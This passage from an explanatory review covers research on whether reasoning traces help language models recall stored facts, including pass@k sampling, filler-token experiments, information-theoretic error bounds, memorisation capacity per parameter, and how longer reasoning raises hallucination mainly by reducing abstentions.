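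When the questions were multiple-choice with four options, reversed ones were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link in both directions and fail only to recall it. A simpler possibility is that once "Oasis" is among the options, a model can check the fact in the direction it learned, from the band to the club, and may not need a link in the other direction. A reasoning trace that lists candidate bands would help for the same reason. These experiments don't show which explanation is right, but under both, the model has stored the fact and can't retrieve it from the question alone.

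### Recall, inference or more varied guesses

Calderon and colleagues considered three ways a trace could raise the number of known facts. It might make the answers more varied, so a right one turns up more often by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, as in the Manchester example. Or it might help the model produce a fact it has stored.

The eight answers to each question allow a test of the first explanation. More varied guessing should increase the number of questions that a model gets right at least once in eight attempts, but not the number it gets right nearly every time. In six models trained to reason, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning increased both numbers, so variety cannot be the main explanation in these models.

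The results were different for Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1, which reason only when a prompt asks them to. The three larger Gemma 3 models were right at least once on more questions but consistently right on fewer, as more varied guessing would produce. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both counts. Recall through reasoning may therefore depend on training a model to reason, not just prompting it for more text. But the model families also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't establish this.

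It is harder to rule out that the model infers answers instead of recalling them. If it did, we might expect reasoning to help with unencoded facts too, but it helps much less with those. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They rely partly on the fact that the questions are simple and need only one fact each, which makes recall the simpler explanation.

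Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Thinking to Recall*. They compared the simple questions in SimpleQA Verified with those labelled as needing reasoning or several steps. If reasoning helped by breaking questions down, the complex ones should gain more from it. They found no sign of that, although there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison. The evidence is not fully independent, because Gekhman and Eran Ofek worked on both papers.

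### A hundred attempts at each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether reasoning only makes fairly likely answers more likely or also brings up answers that the model would otherwise almost never give. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" Each model answered each question up to 100 times with reasoning on and up to 100 times with it off.

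From these samples the researchers calculated pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* sampled answers to a question are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The estimates are then averaged over all questions. Suppose that 2 of 100 answers to a question are correct. Its pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 2%, its pass@10 is 19% and its pass@50 is 75%. At large *k*, the measure therefore shows whether a model can produce the answer at all, even if it rarely does.

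On factual questions, reasoning raised pass@*k* for all three models on both question sets, and the gap between the two modes often widened as *k* grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@*k* nearly doubled at some values of *k*. Some correct answers that hardly ever appeared in 100 attempts without a reasoning trace did appear with one. If reasoning only strengthened answers that were already likely, it would raise pass@*k* at small *k* and the gap would close at large *k*. Earlier studies usually found this pattern when they compared models before and after reasoning training on mathematics and code.

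Users normally get a single answer, however, and a right answer that appears once in 50 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. High pass@*k* shows what better training or a good way to choose among answers might achieve. Gains in ordinary accuracy were often smaller.

To compare experiments, Gekhman and colleagues combined the results for all values of *k* from 1 to 100 into one number, Ω. If r(*k*) is the relative gain in pass@*k* from reasoning, (on − off)/off, then

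Ω = Σ *k* · r(*k*) / Σ *k*.

Ω gives the most weight to large values of *k*. The least accurate model, Qwen3-32B, had the highest Ω, and the researchers infer that weaker models have more stored facts that they cannot reach without reasoning. Qwen3-32B's Ω may be high partly because the metric uses relative gains, so a rise from 10% to 15% counts for more than one from 40% to 50%.

### Reasoning tokens without content

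A reasoning trace adds text about the question and also gives the network more tokens to process before it answers. To separate these effects, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original trace's length, and then had the model answer.

The filler raised accuracy from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. To test whether the reasoning mode alone explained the gain, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." in that mode. This did consistently worse than the long version, so the number of filler tokens mattered.

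For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with it. Its reasoning trace contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search, although the model had no search tool. A filler trace of similar length also led to 2018, but a single "Let me think." led to a wrong answer.

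Meaningless filler text can help because the model, when it produces its answer, can draw on the vectors of all the filler tokens, which the layers have updated using the question. This allows more computation in parallel but not a longer sequence of steps. The researchers fixed the filler in advance, so nothing that the top layer computes for one filler token can enter the bottom layer for the next. When a model writes its own trace, each word carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom, so a name it writes down can be the starting point for its next lookup. Gekhman and colleagues describe extra tokens as a way past the depth limit of a single forward pass, but that applies to text the model writes and not to filler.

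The benefit of filler also has a limit. On SimpleQA Verified, Ω rose with some fluctuation until the input (question and filler together) reached 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. *Thinking to Recall* does not establish the cause of the decline. Thousands of repetitions of one sentence are unlike almost anything in a model's training, and they may interfere with how the model processes the question. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a similar rise, plateau and decline for filler on tasks other than plain recall, such as solving systems of equations.

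No length of filler fully matched the model's own traces over the whole range of *k*, but filler came fairly close for a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions with normal reasoning, compared with 26.2% and 55.4% with filler. The figures for normal reasoning leave out a few dozen questions, so the true differences may be somewhat larger or smaller.

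### Related facts in the trace

Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces for these questions rarely contained logical derivations. They contained candidate answers, search plans and recalled facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that recalling such facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, and called this factual priming.

To test this, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the facts stated in each trace. They removed facts that only repeated the question, along with statements that gave away the correct answer or the one the model had settled on. They then gave the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either in place of the reasoning trace or, with reasoning off, as extra context in the prompt. Because a longer input could help by itself, each version had a control of about the same length, made of repeated filler sentences.

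Both versions clearly beat their controls, so the facts helped through their content, even when the model could not reason about them. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full trace with a much shorter list of facts worked just as well.

The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank, but the list still did considerably better than filler. Some of the gain therefore comes from the answer appearing in the list, and some from facts that do not mention it.

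When asked without reasoning for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the list, without the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and it answered correctly. When they gave it filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. The list seems to make the question easier, because few texts are likely to describe Birendra as the tenth king, but many must mention him right after his predecessor.

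Traces that state facts also lead to correct answers somewhat more often in general. Gekhman and colleagues had sampled 100 traces for each question, and they calculated the accuracy that Gemini 2.5 Flash would reach if it used only the traces that stated at least one new fact. Expected accuracy rose from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. The model produces these facts itself, so some are false, and false ones make a wrong answer more likely.

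### Training a model to recall

Developers have mostly trained models to reason on mathematics and code, where a trace has to work out an answer step by step. A trace that helps recall looks different, so these models may not be using reasoning as well as they could on factual questions. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested this with four models, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to GPT-5.2. They used closed-book questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

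Ma and Hewitt added "think step-by-step" to the prompt, an instruction that should be unnecessary for a model that already reasons as well as it can. Accuracy on the factual questions rose in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 points on average. For gpt-oss-20b, it rose from 60.1% to 61.2% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 32.0% on Natural Questions. On a mathematics benchmark, the three smaller models did slightly worse with the instruction, but GPT-5.2 gained 1.2 points, as much as it gained on facts. Ma and Hewitt conclude that models do not produce their best reasoning about facts by default.

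The instruction had a small effect compared with having a trace at all. When Ma and Hewitt forced gpt-oss-20b to leave its trace empty, its accuracy fell by 15 points to 45.2% on TriviaQA, by 6 points to 24.6% on Natural Questions, and by 55 points to 25.9% on mathematics.

Ma and Hewitt then trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning, a method that makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. The model attempted each TriviaQA training question eight times. An answer that matched the reference exactly earned 1, one that merely contained it earned 0.5, and a badly formatted answer lost 0.1. The reward did not depend on the content of the trace. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model to imitate traces from the original that had led to correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions that neither copy had trained on.

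| Question set | Original model | Trained on its own successful traces | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| StrategyQA | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 |

For all sets except StrategyQA, a second model picked out the single answer gpt-oss-20b had given, which counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Ma and Hewitt also report exact matches with the reference. By that measure, the gain on TriviaQA is 27 points, but much of it comes from the model learning to answer in the expected form, so the 9.9 points in the table are a better estimate of the improvement in recall.

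This compares a trained model with its base model, so the weights differ as well as the traces. Some of the gain on TriviaQA could come from facts that the model learned from the training questions, although the 4.2-point gain on Natural Questions is harder to explain this way. A copy trained on the questions and answers alone, with a stock phrase in place of a trace, got only about 26% of TriviaQA questions right, on a slightly different measure. The benefit therefore seems to depend on letting the model write its own trace. The gain also extended beyond factual recall, with accuracy on the mathematics benchmark rising from 80.9% to 83.9%.

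The trained model's traces do not show what it learned. On TriviaQA, their average length rose only from 94 to 107 tokens. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore, then settled on an invented Pakistani writer. The trained model wrote only that the answer was Rudyard Kipling. Ma and Hewitt found many cases like this, where the trained model reached the answer sooner without reasoning more deeply.

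On SimpleQA, the hardest set, training added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Before training, the model answered only 3.5% of these questions correctly, probably because it has stored few of the facts they ask for.

### Why a short trace is enough

Ma and Hewitt's measurements also show that recall can take few tokens. The original gpt-oss-20b's traces averaged 41 tokens when it answered a TriviaQA question correctly and 174 when it failed. On SimpleQA, the averages were 78 and 126. This means that most successful retrievals happened early, but not that long traces cause errors, because a model that finds an answer quickly can stop, while one that does not tends to keep searching.

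This fits both mechanisms that Gekhman and colleagues identified. Extra tokens give the network more room for computation, but they found that the benefit stops growing and can reverse. Related facts help when they lead to the answer, but a model can recall only a limited number for a given question. Listing the nine earlier kings of Nepal may lead it to the tenth, but a longer account of the dynasty adds little. The success of short fact lists on EntityQuestions suggests that much of an ordinary trace contributes nothing to recall beyond the extra tokens.

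Both mechanisms also depend on what the weights already contain. Extra computation and related facts can make a stored fact easier to reach, which is why Calderon and colleagues saw large gains on encoded facts and small gains on the rest. As a trace gets longer, the facts that these mechanisms make easy to reach will tend to come up first, leaving facts the model has not stored and stored facts it cannot reach.

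Longer reasoning might recover some of the stored facts that the models still miss. In Calderon and colleagues' results, these made up 11% to 12% of all facts for the two strongest models and 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did not vary the length of the trace. Zhao and colleagues did, but they did not check which of the missed facts their models had encoded. Their flat curves suggest that longer traces recover few of these facts, though a direct test would have to measure encoding and vary trace length in the same experiment.

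## Why computation cannot supply a fact that training did not store

Zhao and colleagues explain the plateau with an argument from information theory. Everything in a reasoning trace comes from the question and the model's weights, so if neither contains the answer, the model can only reach it by luck. From this they prove a minimum error rate that stays the same however long the trace gets.

### Arbitrary facts and compute-only procedures

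The argument concerns a simplified type of question that Zhao and colleagues, following Kalai and colleagues, call an arbitrary fact. Each question *c* has a finite list of *m* candidate answers, and the correct answer *A* is equally likely to be any of them:

Pr[*A* = *r* | *c*] = 1/*m* for every candidate *r*.

The answers to different questions are also independent, so learning one does not help with another. Strangers' birthdays are nearly independent. Nothing in a question about one stranger's birthday favours one date over the rest, and storing a million other birthdays does not improve a model's chance of guessing that one.

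A compute-only procedure is any method that queries a trained model without changing its weights or consulting an outside source, such as a search engine. In each of *k* rounds, it sends the model some text and receives a response, and it can choose each new text based on the earlier responses. It then computes a final answer *R̂* from the transcript *T* of everything sent and received. It may also read the probabilities that the model gives to each candidate. Long reasoning traces, majority votes over many samples and attempts by a model to check its own answers all fit this definition.

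### From the true answer to the output

The mutual information between two things is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The unit is the bit, and one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If an answer could be any of 1,024 candidates, the uncertainty, or entropy, is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A clue that narrows the list to 128 candidates leaves 7 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 3 bits of information about the answer. In symbols, with *H* for entropy,

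*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

The true answer can affect a model's output only through a chain of steps:

*A* → *p̂* → *T* → *R̂*,

where *p̂* is the trained model. The true answer influences the training text, which shapes the weights. The weights and the procedure then produce the transcript, and the procedure computes the output from it. Suppose that a man was born on either 3 March or 9 July, and that training would have produced identical weights in both cases. The model would then write the same traces with the same probabilities whichever date was right, so even a million tokens of reasoning could not distinguish the two.

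Zhao and colleagues prove this by following the transcript one round at a time. The procedure chooses its next text from the question and the transcript so far. The model's response depends only on that text and the weights. Neither step uses the true answer except through the weights, so once the weights are fixed, the probability of the whole transcript doesn't depend on the true answer. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then applies. Processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Therefore

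*I*(*A*; *R̂* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *p̂* | *c*).

The right-hand side is the information that the weights hold about the answer. It does not depend on the number of rounds, so the bound is the same however long the trace is. If training gave the model no information about an arbitrary fact, the bound is zero.

### A minimum error rate

Fano's inequality, another standard result, converts this ceiling into a minimum error rate. With information measured in bits,

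Pr[*R̂* ≠ *A* | *c*] ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *p̂* | *c*) + 1) / log₂ *m*.

An abstention counts as an error here. With *m* = 1,024 equally likely answers, log₂ *m* is 10. A model that has stored nothing about the answer must have an error rate of at least 1 − 1/10, or 90%. If it has stored 3 bits about the answer, its error rate must be at least 1 − 4/10, or 60%.

The bound is loose. A model that has stored nothing can only guess, and a guess among 1,024 candidates fails 99.9% of the time, while the bound gives only 90%. The gap comes from one simplification in the proof. After seeing the output, an observer may be unsure whether it is right and, if it is wrong, which candidate is correct. Zhao and colleagues allow one full bit for the first doubt, but if a model is almost always wrong, there is hardly any doubt about whether it is right, so the true figure is close to zero bits.

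For a model that always answers, the minimum error *P* without this simplification satisfies

*h*(*P*) + *P* log₂(*m* − 1) = log₂ *m* − *I*,

where *h*(*P*) = −*P* log₂ *P* − (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *P*. The table compares the two versions for 1,024 candidates.

| Bits stored about the answer | Minimum error, simplified bound | Minimum error, exact version |
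|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 60% | 60.3% |
| 6 | 30% | 31.1% |
| 9 | 0% | 6.5% |

The simplified bound is nearly exact in the middle of the range and poor at both ends. The exact version gives only the lowest possible error, because the actual error also depends on what the stored bits describe. A model could use its 3 bits to narrow every question to 128 candidates, and its guesses would be wrong 99.2% of the time. To bring its error rate near 60%, it would have to use the same information to answer some questions correctly and the rest incorrectly.

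Real answers are rarely equally likely. Zhao and colleagues extend the bound to cover this by replacing log₂ *m* in the numerator with the entropy of the answer given the question:

Pr[*R̂* ≠ *A* | *c*] ≥ (*H*(*A* | *c*) − *I*(*A*; *p̂* | *c*) − 1) / log₂ *m*.

Suppose one of the 1,024 candidates has a 90% chance of being right and the others share the remaining 10% equally. The entropy is then about 1.5 bits, and the theorem's lower bound on the error of a model with no stored information is about 5%. A model that always picked the favourite would be wrong 10% of the time. A model can therefore do well on questions with a predictable answer without having stored the fact. The theorem matters most for questions with many plausible answers.

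Real facts are not independent, so a model can sometimes infer an answer it has not stored, as in the example of Oasis and the Boardwalk club. Zhao and colleagues represent such questions as *A* = *f*(*c*, *K*), where *K* is the background knowledge needed and *f* is the reasoning applied to it. Longer reasoning can help with *f*, but it cannot provide a missing part of *K*.

### How many facts fit in the weights

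The ceiling depends on how much training stored about a fact, which depends partly on how often the fact appeared in the training text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. Since they had generated the facts at random, they could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to reach its accuracy. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter (weight) when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only about 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

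Whether a model stores a fact also depends on the other text in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with junk text, at seven tokens of junk for every useful one. With 100 exposures per fact, this cut the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20, but with 1,000 exposures the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Adding a special marker to the start of each useful passage, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. A model can therefore fail to store a fact that appears a fair number of times in its training text.

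At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. This capacity assumes ideal training on facts alone. Models also need their weights for grammar, reasoning and following instructions, and they train on far more text than they can memorise.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-style models on random token sequences, which have no patterns to learn, and calculated how many bits each model saved when used to compress those sequences. The saving grew with the amount of data until it levelled off, and they took this maximum as the model's capacity. Storing the weights as 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only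 from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra precision went unused. By this estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, while the paper mentions a recent model of that size trained on around 7 terabytes of text.

Two studies from 2026 show how much such estimates depend on the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* gives a much lower figure of about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that learned random labels, based on a straight-line fit across six model widths. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts in the form (Paris, capital_of, France). They searched for the smallest model that could learn every fact in a set, showing each fact up to 40,000 times and tuning the training settings extensively.

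When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, their models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest sets of facts, with signs of levelling off. This is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. The width a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so the attention and MLP layers could remain small as the set grew, which seems to contradict the earlier work. But each new name in the data also needed its own vector in the model's embedding table, and for the largest set, 49,920 facts, this table made up 99% of all parameters.

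| Study | What the models memorised | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures per fact | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | The same, 100 exposures per fact | About 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, at least 1,560 per model | 2.04 to 2.19 |

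Some of the spread probably reflects what each study counted. Morris and colleagues gave credit for partial memorisation, while Basareh and colleagues required a model to learn every fact perfectly. All the models memorised artificial data, so none of these figures measures how many real facts a commercial model has stored. The only findings the studies share are that capacity is at most a few bits per parameter, and that training has to repeat a fact many times to use that capacity well.

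### Factual accuracy and model size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI (2026; not Allen-Zhu's co-author), studies models trained on real text using 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers, from widely known facts to very obscure ones. The questions include the founding years of museums and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. A founding year takes about 9 bits to store even if the model can assume it falls between 1500 and 2025.

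Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Model size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Li attributes this logarithmic pattern to the web, where a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. As models grow, the extra capacity goes to rarer and rarer facts.

Factual recall did not clearly improve over time among models of the same size. For 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li estimated a gain of 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On general benchmarks, researchers have found that small models catch up with much larger older ones within a few years. If factual recall had improved at the rate they reported, the gain would have been about 1.3 points per month. Better training seems to have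 given models of the same size more reasoning ability without storing many more facts in them.

Li's choice of questions somewhat favours this result. He assigned each question to a tier according to which of six models, ordered by size and strength, could answer it. He then dropped the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which would make the relationship between size and accuracy look cleaner than it is. Abstentions also count as wrong, so a cautious model looks smaller than it is. Still, the pattern covers models from 19 developers, most of which were not used to select the questions, and Li reports that Kandpal and colleagues had already found that accuracy on rare facts rises in the same way within one model family.

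Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation by using only some of their weights to process each token. In Li's data, the total number of weights in these models predicted their accuracy better than the number used for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar with artificial facts, where a model that used under 9% of its weights at a time lost only about a quarter of its capacity to store them. A model's knowledge therefore depends more on how many weights it has than on how much computation it does for each token.

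Li also tested 30 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy in 18 of them and by 2.3 points on average, about as much as making the model 40% larger. The gains were largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the most obscure ones, as we would expect if models had not stored those facts. OpenAI's Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which use more computation on each answer, scored only about one point higher than the standard versions, although the difference for GPT-5.4 was 5.5 points.

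Individual models differ widely from the average. Reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 11 points, and Li thinks that such drops come largely from models abstaining more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17 points overall. On the second most obscure tier, its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 46.4%, so it must have stored many obscure facts that it could not produce without a reasoning trace.

### Facts stored too faintly

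So far the argument has treated a fact as either present or missing, but a model may also store it imperfectly. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, derive a minimum error for this case. They imagine *N* possible questions, each with *K* equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to *M* of them and has *B* bits of memory in which to store what it has seen. Averaged over all *N* questions, its error is at least

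(*M*/*N*) · δ(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*) · (1 − 1/*K*).

The first term covers the questions the learner saw, and the second covers those it never saw, on which it can only guess. The function δ(*r*) is the smallest possible error when the learner has *r* bits per fact. It comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect compression. For equally likely answers, δ(*r*) is the solution of the exact equation behind the table of minimum errors above, with *K* in place of *m* and *r* in place of *I*.

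A learner needs log₂ *K* bits to perfectly store a fact with *K* possible answers. With ten possible answers, this is 3.32 bits, so 160 bits of memory can hold about 48 facts without error. If the learner spreads the same 160 bits over 500 facts, each fact gets 0.32 bits, and its error rate on them is at least 65%. Over 2,000 facts, the minimum is 79%, close to the 90% error rate of random guessing. A learner that needs reliable answers does better to store 48 facts perfectly and ignore the rest. Extra data therefore need not make an ideal learner worse, but it stops helping once the memory is full.

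Wang and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way by teaching them invented facts, each linking a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights whose size depends on a number called its rank. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave the wrong digit for names it had trained on.

| Facts taught | Error, rank 4 | Error, rank 16 | Error, rank 64 |
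|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

As the number of training facts grew, the model forgot more of them, though a larger adapter let it train on more facts before recall collapsed. Three other models showed the same pattern with rank-16 adapters. Facts that followed from one another took less capacity to store. When each independent fact determined the answers to ten questions, the error on 8,192 questions was 9%, compared with 45% when every answer was independent.

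This supports the idea that a model can be trained on a fact and still fail to recall it, but it doesn't confirm the formula. Going by Qwen3-8B's published dimensions, a rank-4 adapter has about 3 million weights, while 28,672 random digits hold about 95,000 bits. That is roughly 0.03 bits per weight, far below every capacity estimate above. The adapters probably failed for a reason other than limited capacity, such as too little training, since each fact appeared only about 20 times. Wang and colleagues also warn that an adapter's rank does not correspond to the number of bits in the theory.

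The results on reworded questions may be more relevant to recall. After learning 512 facts, a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave the wrong digit 3.5% of the time when the question used the familiar wording. The error rate rose to 15% on paraphrased questions and 19% when the question expressed the relation differently. With 8,192 facts, the three error rates were 33%, 57% and 63%. A model can therefore store a fact well enough to answer one wording of a question but not another.

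### How far the theorem explains the plateau

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model may fail on a question. A question is information-limited if the weights contain too little information about the answer, and compute-limited if they contain enough but the model fails to extract or use it. More computation can help only with compute-limited questions. (Searching the web changes the position, because it brings in information that the weights lack.)

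The theorem explains the flat curves of small models well. Models such as Qwen3-8B seem to have stored few of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so they are mostly information-limited, and longer traces have very little stored information to use. The same is probably true of larger models on the most obscure questions, where Li found no benefit from reasoning.

The strongest models are harder to explain. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the facts in WikiProfile but still failed to recall some of them with reasoning on. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, most of these failures are compute-limited. If an answer has 1,024 candidates and the weights store all 10 bits needed to identify it, the minimum error is zero, so the theorem does not rule out recovering it with a longer trace. Yet the flat accuracy curves suggest that much longer traces rarely recover such answers.

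The theorem also does not predict the length at which accuracy levels off. Its ceiling is the same for 10 tokens as for 10 million, so accuracy could rise steadily over the first 50,000 tokens without violating it. Experiments show that accuracy levels off at a few hundred tokens, and the cause must lie in how models retrieve facts.

The encoding test may make some facts look more accessible than they are. It gives the model a Wikipedia passage, which itself carries information, and the weights may link that passage to the answer without containing enough to reconstruct the passage from the question alone. Such a fact would count as encoded but would still be partly information-limited when asked about directly. The errors that Wang and colleagues found on reworded questions are consistent with this, although their models learned artificial facts through adapters.

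The right answer may also appear in the transcript but not in the output. This is consistent with the theorem, since the output can carry less information about the answer than the transcript does. If the model cannot reliably identify a right answer that appears only rarely, further computation mostly produces more candidates.

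## Longer reasoning and the decision to answer

A model that has not stored a fact can still avoid a wrong answer by abstaining. Longer reasoning rarely adds many correct answers on closed-book questions, but it can change how often a model answers. In several of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, longer reasoning led the model to attempt more questions and give many more wrong answers, while accuracy stayed about the same.

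### Answer rate and error rate

The hallucination ratio, which is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, is the product of two quantities:

hallucination ratio = answer rate × error rate on attempted questions.

The table shows how they interact for an invented model that answers the same 100 questions with short and then with long reasoning traces.

| | Short traces | Long traces |
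|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 33 |
| Abstentions | 50 | 30 |
| Answer rate | 50% | 70% |
| Error rate on attempted questions | 30% | 47% |
| Hallucination ratio | 15% | 33% |

In this example, longer reasoning leaves the first 50 answers unchanged, but the model now also attempts 20 questions on which it had abstained. It gets two right and 18 wrong, so accuracy rises by two points while the number of wrong answers more than doubles. If the extra answers had been as reliable as the first 50, 14 would have been right. But a model that abstains sensibly has already answered the questions it knows best, so we should expect its extra answers to be worse.

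The information-theoretic limit on accuracy also sets a minimum for the hallucination ratio. If a question has *m* equally likely answers and the weights hold *I* bits of information about the right one, accuracy cannot exceed (*I* + 1)/log₂ *m*. Zhao and colleagues therefore derive

hallucination ratio ≥ answer rate − (*I* + 1)/log₂ *m*.

With 1,024 candidates and 3 stored bits, accuracy can be at most 40%. A model that answers 70% of such questions must therefore get at least 30% of all the questions wrong, and one that answers 90% must get at least 50% wrong. Zhao and colleagues found in their experiments that longer reasoning raised the answer rate. The theorem does not predict this increase, and they leave its cause to future work.

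### Wrong answers as traces get longer

On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's hallucination ratio rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average trace grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The ratio rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, with traces more than eight times as long at high effort as at low. Zhao and colleagues saw the same trend on FACTS Parametric and FRAMES. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratio rose by more than five points on all three question sets, while Claude Sonnet 4's hardly changed.

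GPT-5's results are detailed enough to estimate how accurate its extra answers were. At low effort, it got 41.4% of the SimpleQA questions right and 14.9% wrong. At high effort, its wrong answers rose 9 points to about 24% and its F-score stayed at around 52%, which implies that it got 43% or 44% right. So for every 100 questions, GPT-5 attempted about 11 more at high effort, getting about two of them right and nine wrong. These numbers are rough because Zhao and colleagues rounded the F-score, but the extra answers were clearly much less reliable than its low-effort answers, about three quarters of which were right.

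In GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, low-effort reasoning reduced hallucination compared with no reasoning, but high effort increased it again. Without reasoning, GPT-5 got 24.5% of the SimpleQA questions wrong. Low effort cut this by almost ten points, and high effort returned it to about its original level, although the model then gave about twice as many right answers as without reasoning. GPT-5 mini's hallucination ratio fell from 82.4% without reasoning to 40.6% at low effort, then rose above 55% at high effort.

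Two models gave fewer wrong answers as they reasoned for longer. Grok-3 mini's hallucination ratio fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA, 8.0 on FACTS Parametric and 1.7 on FRAMES. The ratio for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open-weight model, fell by over 12 points on SimpleQA as its average trace grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens, and by around 8 points on the other two benchmarks. The model still gave more wrong answers than comparable models such as Qwen3-8B.

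### Where the new wrong answers came from

Longer reasoning could produce more wrong answers by leading a model to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, or to answer a question on which it would otherwise have abstained. To find out which happened, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's replies to the same question at two reasoning levels. They kept the questions that the model got wrong at only one level and checked whether its reply at the other level was a right answer or an abstention.

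For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new wrong answers at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort. The share was over 85% on FACTS Parametric and FRAMES, and the other models with rising hallucination ratios followed the same pattern. Longer reasoning therefore seldom turned these models' right answers into wrong ones.

The other two models also improved mostly through changes in their willingness to answer. When Grok-3 mini answered a SimpleQA question incorrectly at low effort but not at high effort, it abstained at high effort 93.1% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figure was 88.8%. Longer reasoning would reduce the errors users see from these models, but it would turn few of those errors into right answers.

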